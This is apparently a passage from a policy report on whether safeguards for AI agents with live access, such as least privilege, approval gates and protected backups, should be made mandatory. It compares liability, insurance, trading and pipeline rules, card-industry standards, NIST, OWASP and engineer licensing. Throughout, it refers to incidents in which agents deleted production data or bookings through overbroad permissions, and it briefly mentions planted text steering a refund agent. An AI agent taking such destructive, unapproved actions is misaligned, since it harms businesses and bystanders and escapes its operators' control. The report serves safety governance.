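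Recovering money after a case like PocketOS would be harder. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so their claims would depend largely on the terms, and software suppliers often cap their liability. The people who arrived to collect cars had dealt with the rental firms, not PocketOS. To sue PocketOS, they would probably have to prove negligence, and courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties have no contract. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would have little chance of recovering anything.

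The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and allows claims for destroyed data. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they don't use professionally, so the rental firms couldn't claim for their bookings. Gori told Soares that the directive also lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. For an AI system, courts may have to decide whether it is enough that the manufacturer didn't want the harm, or whether they should examine what the manufacturer did to prevent it.

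A court deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care may consider what official guidance recommended, so negligence law can turn voluntary advice into something closer to a duty. Courts could use the six agencies' advice of May 2026 this way. Because it came out after the PocketOS deletion, it would count for more against another company that leaves a powerful token where an agent can find it.

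| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Binding? | Off-limits actions | Privileges | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | None for operations agents; the Act's bans concern uses such as social scoring | Only what the provider's instructions specify | Ability to oversee and stop the system; two people must confirm some biometric matches |
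| EU | GDPR | Yes, for personal data | None named | Security appropriate to the risk | Not specified |
| EU | DORA and its technical rules | Yes, for financial firms | None specific to agents | Least privilege and separation of duties | Required for changes to computer systems |
| Montana | Right to Compute Act | Yes, for AI-controlled critical infrastructure | Left to the deployer's policy | Left to the deployer's policy | Left to the deployer's policy |
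| California | AB 316 | Yes, in lawsuits | None | None | None |
| Australia | Technical standard, addendum on agents | "Must" for government agencies; no penalty named | Agents assigning themselves access | Own identity and only the access needed | Intervention must be possible; approvals for high-impact tools recommended |
| Australia | Measures planned after the Medicare breach | Not yet law | None announced | None announced | None announced |
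| China | Personal Information Protection Law | Yes, for personal information | None specific to agents | Reasonable permissions | Not specified for agents' actions |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | No | Left to the deployer | Restricted tools and data | Recommended at important points, such as irreversible actions |

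## Whether the practices should be mandatory

Outside banking, the law rarely requires a deployer to limit a credential's permissions or hold a deletion for approval, though it may make the deployer pay after a loss. Lawmakers considering a mandate need to know whether deployers already have enough reason to take these precautions, and whether a rule would get them to do it properly. Mandates for agents are too new to show results, so the best evidence comes from two older sets of rules, for stock trading and pipelines.

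### Losses that fall on other people

A hypothetical company that, like PocketOS, stores other businesses' bookings could spend $40,000 a year to run a gate that holds deletions and keep backups its agent can't reach. This would cut the yearly chance of a destructive error from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An error would cost the company $1 million and its customers $4 million.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving |
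|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Customers | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Both together | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The safeguard would cost the company $40,000 and save it $15,000, a net loss of $25,000. It would save the company and its customers $75,000 in total, a net gain of $35,000. Economists call the customers' share of the losses an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who makes the decision. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn the safeguard down, even after reading the official advice.

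The gap narrows if customers can punish the company by leaving. If an error drove away enough of them to raise the company's own loss to about $2.7 million, the safeguard would pay for itself. The rental firms that use PocketOS could at least move to a competitor. The stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no such option, because they had no dealings with Andrew or his agent.

Competition makes it harder for companies to adopt safeguards. A rival that skips them can charge less or release features sooner, and customers can compare prices more easily than credentials. Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher, told Soares that AI companies remain under strong pressure to move quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A company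 has more need for its rivals to join a pause if slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. These companies develop models, but a deployer deciding whether to delay a launch has a similar problem.

The safeguards are familiar. Least privilege dates from 1975, and Railway's delay on deletions only extended a feature it already had. Yet within nine months of the Replit deletion, excessive permissions had let agents do similar damage at Amazon and PocketOS.

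Replit, Amazon and Railway all made changes without a regulator forcing them to, which people who prefer voluntary practice can cite in its favor. But each company fixed its own product after the damage, and Replit's change didn't protect Railway's customers. Nobody has counted how many companies learned from these incidents and avoided one of their own, so it is unclear how well voluntary learning works.

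Some people calling for binding rules have developers mainly in mind. Brando Benifei, the European lawmaker, told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules and fines large enough to deter irresponsible companies. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that a voluntary accord lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. A deployer that sets its own approval threshold also judges itself, but it usually loses something when its agent fails, so it has more reason to be careful than a company whose errors harm only others.

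### Objections to binding rules

Mandatory rules can become outdated as technology improves. Signé and Yee Amezaga (2026), in *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, argue that agents strain existing ways of governing AI. According to 虎嗅网's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese-language account of their article, agents' accuracy on computer tasks rose from 12 to 66.3 per cent in 2025. A rule drafted at the start of that year would have been designed for much weaker agents. According to the same account, very fine permissions cancel the efficiency an agent brings, while loose ones let it act in ways nobody expected.

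This is a good argument against naming products or settings in a law, but a weaker one against requiring a principle such as least privilege, which has lasted through fifty years of changes in computing. A legislator could also require each deployer to set narrow permissions without deciding how narrow they must be for each task.

Companies can comply with even a well-written rule without becoming more secure. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association, whose members supply most US gas customers, told Congress in 2024 that "check-the-box" compliance is not the same as security. A retailer could satisfy an approval rule by having a supervisor click "yes" 400 times a day without reviewing the requests. Supporters of mandates can reply that a regulator may ask for proof that a safeguard works, such as a test in which an attempt to delete a backup is blocked, but inspectors would need the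 skill to run that test.

Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. Suppose a company a tenth the size of the one in the example faces the same risks, but an error would cost it and its customers $500,000 in total. The safeguard would save them $7,500 a year but still cost $40,000, so requiring it would waste $32,500 a year. At that price, the safeguard is worth requiring only where an error would cost at least $2.7 million in total.

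The cost depends heavily on the type of rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compares proposed US rules for infrastructure. One would require about 316,000 organisations to report cyber incidents, at an estimated cost to industry of $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 per organisation a year. Another would require security programmes and cost about 293 transport operators $2.14 billion over ten years, or an average of $730,000 each per year. Costs would vary widely between operators, since 71 of them are bus companies that would only have to report incidents.

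The reporting rule exempts many small businesses unless their work is especially sensitive. An exemption based only on size would be a mistake for agents, because a company with ten employees may hold the bookings of hundreds of others. The amount that outsiders could lose is a better threshold, though it is harder to measure than headcount.

Rules from different regulators can also conflict. In *Surface Transportation*, testimony from the US Congress's audit office, Sherman (2024) recalls that four federal agencies once gave states conflicting requirements for protecting data. They disagreed even on how many failed log-ins should lock a user out. If regulators for health, payments and privacy each wrote a rule for agents, a pharmacy might need three different settings for one agent.

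Definitions also cause trouble, as Sergey Lagodinsky warned over the EU's AI Act, and a company could try to escape a rule on agents by calling its agent a script. A rule could avoid defining agents by applying to any software that can delete customer records or send payments without a person approving each action. The stock-trading rule similarly covers brokers with direct access to an exchange, however they produce their orders.

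That approach also deals with Amazon's claim that its outage was an ordinary failure of access control, because a law can require narrower roles for engineers, scripts and agents alike.

The objection about delay is harder to answer, because some work can't wait. Starks (2026) reports in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that the FBI wants organisations to replace quarterly software updates with continuous patching based on risk. A two-day approval adds about 2 per cent to a 90-day cycle but 29 per cent to a weekly one. Denbow complained of a similar effect at gas companies, which had to rearrange planned security work while they waited for a regulator to approve changes to their plans.

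A rule can avoid most of this by basing the need for approval on how serious an action's consequences could be. The retailer could let its agent patch one server at a time without approval if staff have tested the patch and can reverse it, but require approval to patch them all at once. Mandates can also speed up patching. Since 2022 the US has required operators of important pipelines to patch their critical systems in good time.

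### Liability, insurance and contracts instead

The company in the example would buy the safeguard voluntarily if it had to pay for all the harm it caused, or even if it expected to pay only 42 per cent of its customers' losses. Liability also lets a company choose the cheapest precaution that works, which may be one that no regulator thought of. California has moved slightly toward such liability by barring defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

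But the company probably wouldn't have to pay 42 per cent of the losses through lawsuits. If half the losses led to successful claims, and those claims recovered half the money, it would pay 25 per cent. The safeguard would then save the company $30,000 a year, which is less than its price. Liability caps in suppliers' contracts could lower the company's share further.

A company also can't lose more money than it has, however much harm it does. If it has $2 million, cutting the risk by 1.5 percentage points is again worth at most $30,000 to it.

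Insurance could help by replacing a rare loss with a yearly premium. An insurer covering the full $5 million would expect to pay $100,000 a year in claims without the safeguard and $25,000 with it. If the insurer passed on the difference, the company would have reason to spend $40,000 on the safeguard to save $75,000 on its premium.

That depends on the insurer knowing the risks and checking the safeguard. Nobody has a reliable failure rate for agents with live access, and Jing's experiment found defects that a review of the design had missed. If the insurer charges careful and careless customers the same because it can't tell them apart, insurance makes things worse, because the company no longer bears even its own $1 million loss. Insurance also covers only what the company would otherwise lose or owe, so it gives the company no reason to protect people who have no claim against it.

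Customers could instead pay for safety directly. If the company has 500 customers, charging each one $50 more a year would cover the $25,000 shortfall, and each would avoid $120 in expected losses. Large customers can arrange this, as banks do when they write security standards into suppliers' contracts. A rental firm with one branch can't inspect its supplier's credentials, so it has little reason to pay extra for a promise of safety.

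These alternatives all assume that a company protects itself once it has enough to lose, but a trading firm's experience in 2012 is a reason to doubt that.

### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

Brokers once let some customers send orders straight to a stock exchange without checking them first. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the Market Access Rule to stop this. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that give customers access, and it requires the broker, not the customer, to control the checks.

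The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, explains that these checks must deal with erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The checks come between the software that produces an order and the exchange that carries it out, like a policy gate between an agent and its tools.

The last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC (2013) traced the loss to an old function in Knight's order-routing software. Knight had broken the function in 2005 by moving some code, but hadn't removed it. In July 2012 staff installed new code incorrectly, which triggered the old function.

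The router then could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders, and Knight ended up with several billion dollars' worth of shares it didn't want. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

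Knight did not require a second technician to review new code. It had a limit on the account that received the shares, but had not linked it to anything that could stop new orders, and it relied on people to watch its overall exposure. If the losses built up evenly, they came to about $10 million a minute, which left little time for a person to notice the problem, understand it and intervene. An automatic stop after two minutes would have limited the losses to about $20 million.

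Knight's failure supports both sides of the debate over mandates. The rule called for the right safeguards, but Knight failed while it was in force. A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the fault almost at once, and the SEC listed its absence among Knight's violations. Knight seems to have failed despite the rule because of how it complied. Its annual review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without covering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply.

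The Knight case was also the SEC's first under the rule, so before August 2012 a broker had little reason to expect the SEC to check, although Nasdaq had acted against another broker in December 2011. Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost.

Those losses count against the view that self-interest is enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that they nearly bankrupted the firm. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a competitor. Knight bore most of the direct cost, so the externality in the earlier example does not explain its missing safeguards. Its managers apparently overlooked the risk. Greater liability does little when a company hasn't noticed a danger, but a specific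 rule might have drawn Knight's attention to it.

### What the trading rule achieved

Before the rule took effect, critics doubted it was needed or expected it to do harm. The Mercatus Center's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, a review by a research centre that generally favours free markets, says the rule was based on a "presumption that erroneous trades may dramatically impact prices". Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, told a conference that the rule could create a market in which brokers trade fast and their customers slowly, and Markets Media quotes him warning of "significant damage".

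The presumption has held up well. Knight's orders disrupted the prices of more than 140 stocks. A Merrill Lynch trader who feared that part of an order was stuck entered a new one to sell 150,000 shares just before the market closed. The share price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of trading, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*. Both incidents happened while the rule was in force, and the exchanges found that Merrill had violated it.

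Afshar was partly right about speed. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, a study of the rule's effect, found that the new checks slowed orders down and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market. But trading conditions improved overall. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares had more time to update their prices when news arrived, so they lost less to faster traders, and other investors found it easier to trade.

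That is evidence of an effect on liquidity, the ease of buying and selling, but not on the number of erroneous orders. The benefit also arises because one trader's speed in a stock market often causes another's loss, so slowing down a refund agent doesn't help anyone in the same way.

It is much less certain whether the rule made disasters rarer. In *Checking the Unchecked*, Craig (2016) credits it with laying the foundation for a stronger financial system, but Craig worked for a company that sells trading software. Regulators also introduced other protections, such as limits on how far a share price may move before trading pauses, so the effect of this one rule is hard to isolate.

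Fifteen years of a binding rule have not led all US brokers to adopt the basic safeguard of reasonable limits on orders. FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, reported in *Market Access Controls* (2017) that some firms fell short on setting financial limits and monitoring their total exposure. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* (2026) still listed firms without reasonable limits on orders. Inspectors tend to report the firms that fail, so these findings don't show what share of brokers comply.

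The wording may be partly to blame. The SEC avoided detailed requirements so that brokers could fit their controls to their own business. Law360's *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule* (2021) argues that without formal guidance, brokers had to infer their obligations from a decade of enforcement cases and about $80 million in fines. A small deployer under a similarly flexible rule for agents might spend more on legal advice than on backups.

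### Pipeline security before and after Colonial

US pipeline security policy moved from voluntary advice to detailed orders and then to flexible ones in little more than a decade. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, published voluntary guidelines in 2010 and added more on cybersecurity after a Chinese hacking campaign. TSA could have issued binding rules but preferred to visit companies and advise them.

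Denbow defends that approach as a partnership that suited very different pipelines. But it depended on staff who knew the industry, and around 2012 TSA cut its pipeline branch from 14 people to one. The Congressional Research Service adds that critics called the results uneven and that TSA didn't track who followed the guidelines. Nobody can therefore say how well the voluntary system worked.

In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The company shut 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline for about a week. The Transportation Security Administration issued its first binding order that month and a second in July, with specific measures and deadlines.

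The industry objected strongly to the second order. Denbow told Congress that some measures were unattainable and had made pipelines more vulnerable, and called the first orders "a textbook case study of what a regulator should not do". In JPT's *TSA Eases Pipeline Cybersecurity Rules Issued After Colonial Hack*, Suzanne Lemieux of the American Petroleum Institute blamed TSA's haste in writing them. So many companies asked for exceptions and extra time that the requests overwhelmed TSA's cyber team, according to a Politico report cited by SecurityWeek.

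Denbow and Lemieux represent companies that had to pay for the measures, and Denbow gives no figures for the added vulnerability. But TSA concedes much of the criticism. In *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector*, Gorman and Lorincz (2024) told Congress on the agency's behalf that its first approach was "too prescriptive" and made it harder for companies to respond quickly to new threats.

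TSA (2022) replaced most of the detailed measures that July with four outcomes. Operators must:

- keep the computers that run the pipeline working safely if an attacker gets into the office network, and the reverse;
- prevent unauthorised access to critical systems;
- monitor those systems for threats;
- patch them in good time, according to risk.

Each operator writes a plan for achieving these outcomes. TSA approves the plan, and the operator must test its measures regularly. This answers the objection that every company is different, while still requiring all of them to act. The gas association welcomed the change. Its board had endorsed reasonable cybersecurity regulation in 2021, and its objection was to how TSA had written the mandate.

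By May 2024 TSA had inspected every pipeline operator covered by the orders at least once, and by that autumn it had approved all their plans. It had also approved 99 per cent of their plans for testing whether the measures worked. These figures show that operators did what the paperwork required and that TSA knew far more about their security than it had under the voluntary guidelines, but they don't show that pipelines became harder to attack.

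According to HSToday's summary, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, found that several critical operators had missed requirements in the second order. TSA also had no formal system for tracking which problems remained. The inspector general still thought the orders, as designed, should strengthen pipelines if operators carried them out.

There is even less evidence that TSA's orders worked. Sherman reported that they did not match leading practices against ransomware, the threat that had prompted the orders. As of November 2024, the department had not determined how widely transport companies followed those practices, and it had no routine way to measure whether federal support reduced the risk. Without such measurements, a year with few attacks could be due to the orders or to attackers choosing other targets.

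Flexible rules can also remain temporary for a long time. TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 but had not finished it by June 2026, more than five years after the attack. Meanwhile, it has renewed its orders every year. Denbow says this makes multi-year investment difficult because each version adds or changes requirements. A government that rushed out emergency rules after a serious failure by an agent could end up in the same position.

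Both precedents are more useful as lessons than as models to copy. In each, regulators identified sensible protections, some firms failed to install them, and supervisors were slow to notice. The precedents support rules that specify a result and how inspectors can test for it, but they don't show how many disasters a mandate for agents would prevent.

### Mandates for critical infrastructure only

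One compromise is to regulate only the organisations whose failure would do the most harm. TSA's proposed rule covers about 293 operators, few enough for inspectors to visit. The cost of a safeguard is also easier to justify for a pipeline than for a small shop, since a week without fuel affects millions of people who can't choose another supplier.

A mandate needs enforcement. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that, according to government auditors, US federal agencies have not met security requirements for computers that control physical equipment. A coalition is asking for another binding directive. If the government hasn't carried out its own mandates, a new directive without deadlines and inspections may not work much better.

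The White House has also been promoting cooperation. *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint* (Geller, 2026) describes its work with Texas on protecting water systems as a model for other infrastructure. Unlike a legal duty alone, a partnership can give a small water company expertise it could not afford. The pipeline guidelines suggest that the government should also keep track of what its partners do.

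The main weakness of a rule limited to infrastructure is that it would have missed most of the known incidents, including those involving PocketOS, the gym's booking system and Lemkin's project on Replit. Lawmakers could extend the rule to any company whose agent might cause outsiders losses above a set amount, but then many companies would have to estimate those losses and would be tempted to underestimate them.

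### Safe defaults on platforms

Lawmakers could instead require platforms to sell their tools with the safest reasonable settings on by default. A hosting company would have to offer tokens with narrow permissions, delay permanent deletions and keep backups out of reach of the credential that can delete the original. Customers who needed something else could change the settings.

This largely removes the cost problem for small companies. Suppose a platform with 10,000 customers spends $2 million a year on such defaults, or $200 per customer. The company with $500,000 at stake could not justify spending $40,000 to cut its risk by 1.5 percentage points. But spending $200 would be worthwhile even if the defaults achieved only a tenth of that reduction, because they would still cut its expected losses by $750 a year.

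The Market Access Rule similarly makes the broker that provides access responsible for the checks. This arrangement is weak when the broker is also the trader, as Knight was, because the company sending bad orders is also the one that has to stop them. An independent platform that checks a customer's agent doesn't have this conflict, but Amazon did when it ran its own agent on its own cloud.

Defaults can't cover everything. Railway can delay the deletion of any storage volume, but it can't know that a $180 refund needs a supervisor's approval or that a stranger's place on a waiting list matters. Deployers that run their own servers would also escape the rule. Customers who find a delay annoying will switch it off, unless the law makes a few protections permanent. A 48-hour window to recover deleted data is a good candidate because it rarely interferes with legitimate work. It would need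 an exception for people with a legal right to have their data erased quickly.

### Comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a deployer follows a list of recommended practices or explains why it doesn't. British listed companies have long reported on their boards this way. A shop whose agent can only read stock levels could explain in one sentence why it has no approval step, while the retailer would have to explain why its agent can refund $50 without approval.

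This suits agents because so much depends on context, and it costs small companies little. It would also have made PocketOS ask what its token could do, if someone there had taken the question seriously. Knight's certificate shows that a company can sign a statement without looking for the danger. Customers may not read the explanations, and a stranger harmed by an agent would learn about them too late.

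The explanations would matter more if courts and insurers acted on them. A court could treat a false explanation as evidence of negligence, and an insurer could refuse cover or raise its price. A regulator could also collect the explanations along with incident reports, and compare how often companies that do and don't follow a practice suffer the loss it is meant to prevent. Lawmakers would need that comparison to decide which recommendations should be compulsory, and neither the SEC's fines nor TSA's approvals provide it.

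## Who should write the rules

Under a comply-or-explain rule, someone still has to write the practices that companies must either follow or explain not following. Ideally, whoever writes them would know the systems, be independent of those who profit from agents, revise the rules quickly and be able to enforce them. The ratings below are rough, and no candidate does well on all four criteria.

| Author | Knowledge of the systems | Independence from those who profit | Speed of revision | Power to bind |
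|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Best, for their own systems | None | Hours or days | Only their own staff and software |
| Model developers | Know the model, not the site | None | Days or weeks | Settings that users can often change |
| Platform providers | Know the tools, not the business | None | Days or weeks | Firm, for customers who stay |
| Standards bodies | Broad and technical | Partial | Months or years | None, unless a contract or law adopts the standard |
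| Government technical agencies | Broad and technical | Fairly good | Months or years | Little directly |
| Sector regulators | Good on the sector, uneven on software | Fairly good | Weeks in an emergency, otherwise years | Strong within the sector |
| A licensed profession | Good, if members work on such systems | Partial, since employers pay them | Untested | Strong over members, if the law requires a licence |

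### Rules that companies set for themselves

Unlike an outside expert, the retailer's engineers know which server runs the warehouse's fire alarms. They can also change a rule in an afternoon. But their employer saves money when they leave out a safeguard, and their rules apply only to its own staff and software.

When developers and platforms choose default settings, they make rules for every deployer who doesn't change them. A legislature would have needed months or years to make a change like Anthropic's switch from manual approval to an automated check in Claude Code.

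The defaults differ in how strict they are and whether users can override them. Cursor's approval step is on by default and Supabase's read-only mode is off, but users can change either setting. Replit's agent can't modify the production database directly, even if the user wants it to.

Commercial interests affect who gets which protection. Cursor lets only its enterprise customers stop an agent from editing a project's rules, although small firms need this protection just as much.

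Some vendors also publish design rules. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a system built around the principle that "an agent never approves its own action". Instead, an open-source policy engine decides whether to allow or deny actions. This is sound advice, but Oracle's customers don't have to follow it.

### OWASP's testable standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is closer to a rulebook than the group's well-known lists of risks. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other systems likely to face sophisticated attacks. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2, but leaves the choice to each organisation.

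One requirement is that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, decides access. Jing takes such requirements as a sign that industry frameworks now assume such a component between the agent and the system. The requirement rules out relying on an instruction, which was the only safeguard Lemkin had at Replit, but it doesn't specify how strict the software must be. In the PocketOS case, ordinary software at Railway decided whether the agent could delete the storage volume, and it allowed the deletion because the token was valid.

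Other requirements leave similar gaps for the deployer to fill. For example, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" requires the deployer to replace credentials regularly, but a schedule of once every five years would comply.

OWASP locks each version after releasing it and warns that the numbering of requirements may change in the next one. A law or contract that adopts the standard should therefore name the version. Otherwise, a company's obligations could change without anyone deciding to change them.

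OWASP's generative AI project has more than 30,000 members, but OWASP isn't free of commercial interests. In September 2026, it announced four new sponsors that all sell security products: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Security companies gain when a standard calls for more safeguards, so their bias is probably the opposite of deployers' bias. Auditors gain too. Beard, who recommends the standard to security chiefs as practical and vendor-neutral in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, works for LRQA, an assurance firm that could sell assessments against it.

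### NIST's agent initiative

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, announced in February 2026, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols between agents, and research on identity and security testing. NIST doesn't profit from agents, but its stated aims include wide adoption and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

NIST has since published several documents on agents:

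- In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, reported that commenters widely thought familiar security principles still applied to agents but needed adapting.
- From August to October, it issued its posts on agent identity, including Booth's, and its guidelines on protecting tokens.
- On 16 October, it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA.
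- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) comes closest to the proposed limits. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for advanced AI. The document advises organisations to give an agent only the access its task needs and, where possible, to restrict its network connections to a strict list. OpenAI could have prevented the Medicare breach by following the advice on network connections.

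But the three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the closed environments used for such tests. The agencies' definitions reflect that purpose. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. If planted text tricked the retailer's agent into paying a refund, the agencies would treat the refund as directed by an attacker, so it wouldn't count. Deployers have to worry about both kinds of action, so they would need a wider definition.

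NIST's slower work may matter more in the end. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI. Six months later, it was still collecting comments on an outline of the part about predictive AI, which doesn't act on other systems. US federal agencies have to choose their safeguards from that catalogue, so a chapter on agents could become binding for them without a new law.

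NIST is not a regulator, so its advice is optional for everyone else, but it can gain force indirectly. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells clients that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers demand, especially in finance. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) write in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect." They expect courts to use a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care and insurers to build it into their terms.

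If they are right, the people who comment on a NIST draft are helping to write rules for companies that never saw it.

### What industry asked NIST for

More than 930 organisations and individuals answered NIST's request for comments on agent security, which closed in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, count over 80 substantive filings. The most common request was that NIST extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, all argued for at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and always gives the same answer to the same input. A law requiring such a layer, which is close to what OWASP requires, would have support from some of the companies it affected.

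Nearly all the trade associations argued against making safety controls mandatory. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, warned that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents "without meaningfully improving privacy and security outcomes". Two banking associations asked for voluntary guidance that doesn't favour any particular technology. Another technology group, TechNet, said early mandates could lock in security methods before anyone knows which work best.

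TechNet offered aviation as its model because regulators there set required outcomes based on risk and leave the design to manufacturers. The comparison is a fair argument against prescriptive rules but a poor argument for voluntary guidance, because an airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design.

Wallsten and Oh Lam list about 70 filers, mostly companies and trade associations. The rest include some universities and think tanks and one state privacy agency, but no consumer organisation. Individuals could also comment, but the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list would probably not have known that a consultation in Washington concerned them.

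### Sector regulators

Regulators such as the SEC and TSA can compel a company to act, and they know their industries better than NIST does. The EU's rules for financial firms already require least privilege, which no general AI law does. But a regulator's knowledge depends on its staff, and TSA's pipeline branch once had only one person.

Sector regulators also don't cover every company. No sector regulator tells PocketOS or the retailer how to secure its computers, although the company that handles the retailer's card payments may set security requirements for the retailer by contract.

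### The card industry's private rules

Shops that accept cards follow a security standard written by private experts. The main card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, in 2004 and set up a council to maintain it in 2006. Contracts make it binding. The networks require the banks that process card payments to make their merchants comply. A bank can pass a network's fine on to the merchant or stop processing the merchant's payments. The largest merchants undergo a formal assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

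The standard overlaps with the proposed rules for agents. Since March 2025 it has required least privilege for software accounts as well as people's accounts. If the retailer's agent can reach card data, its account should already be limited to the access it needs. The current major version also gives larger companies some flexibility, because a company can meet a requirement's objective with a safeguard of its own design, provided an assessor tests it.

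The council released version 4.0 in March 2022 and gave companies until March 2025 to adopt its newest requirements, so having a private body write the rules was not especially fast.

Many companies have not stayed compliant even when contracts require it. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 55.4 per cent of organisations in its 2016 data were still fully compliant when assessors checked them between yearly validations. By 2019 the figure had fallen to 27.9 per cent. These companies had passed before, so the decline suggests that many prepared for the assessment and then let safeguards lapse.

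It is hard to say how many breaches the standard prevents. Verizon reported in 2015 that, in ten years of investigations, it had never found a breached company that was fully compliant at the time. But if 72 per cent of companies fall short at an ordinary check, most breached companies would also fall short even if the standard prevented no breaches. An investigator who knows a breach happened also looks harder for a lapse.

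Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee safety. Assessors certified the American retailer Target as compliant in September 2013. Before the end of the year, thieves entered its network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took data on about 40 million cards. The contractor's account gave them access to the payment system, much as a token for web addresses gave access to PocketOS's database.

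Cloud platforms could copy the card industry by writing rules for agents into their terms of service, but they would have less power to enforce those rules. A few networks handle most cards, so a shop that loses its card processing loses much of its trade, whereas a company that dislikes its hosting provider's rules can move to another provider. The card networks also had their own reason to act, because they and their banks bear much of the cost of fraud. A hosting provider loses little when a customer's agent deletes bookings. Its contract would help outsiders only if it covered harm to them, and they have no part in negotiating it.

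A government can make a privately written standard compulsory. In 2009, Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with PCI DSS, while private experts kept writing the standard's details.

### Licensing the engineers

Another approach is to regulate the people who build the systems. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes requiring AI engineers to have a licence, as doctors and lawyers do. A federal or state law would create a licensing body made up of AI engineers. It would decide which work needs a licence and who qualifies, perhaps through a degree, an exam or years of experience. It would also write mandatory codes of conduct and technical guidelines, and update them as the field changed.

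Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer to a professional board, which could fine the engineer, put them on probation or, in serious cases, take away their licence. People harmed by bad engineering could also sue for malpractice. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors.

Sharma's most useful argument for agents is that a licence gives an engineer grounds to refuse. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so an engineer there who objects to giving Kiro a powerful role is obstructing a company goal. A licensed engineer could reply that approving the connection would break the profession's rules and put their licence at risk, and that ordering it would expose Amazon to liability too.

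That protection depends on what the rules require. Sharma wants courts to judge engineers by the customary standard of their profession instead of the ordinary test of reasonable care. If most engineers leave broad tokens in files that agents can read, an engineer who does the same may be excused under that standard. Sharma answers that professions begin with crude minimum standards against the worst practices and refine them over time. A ban on leaving such tokens within agents' reach could be one of the first standards for agents.

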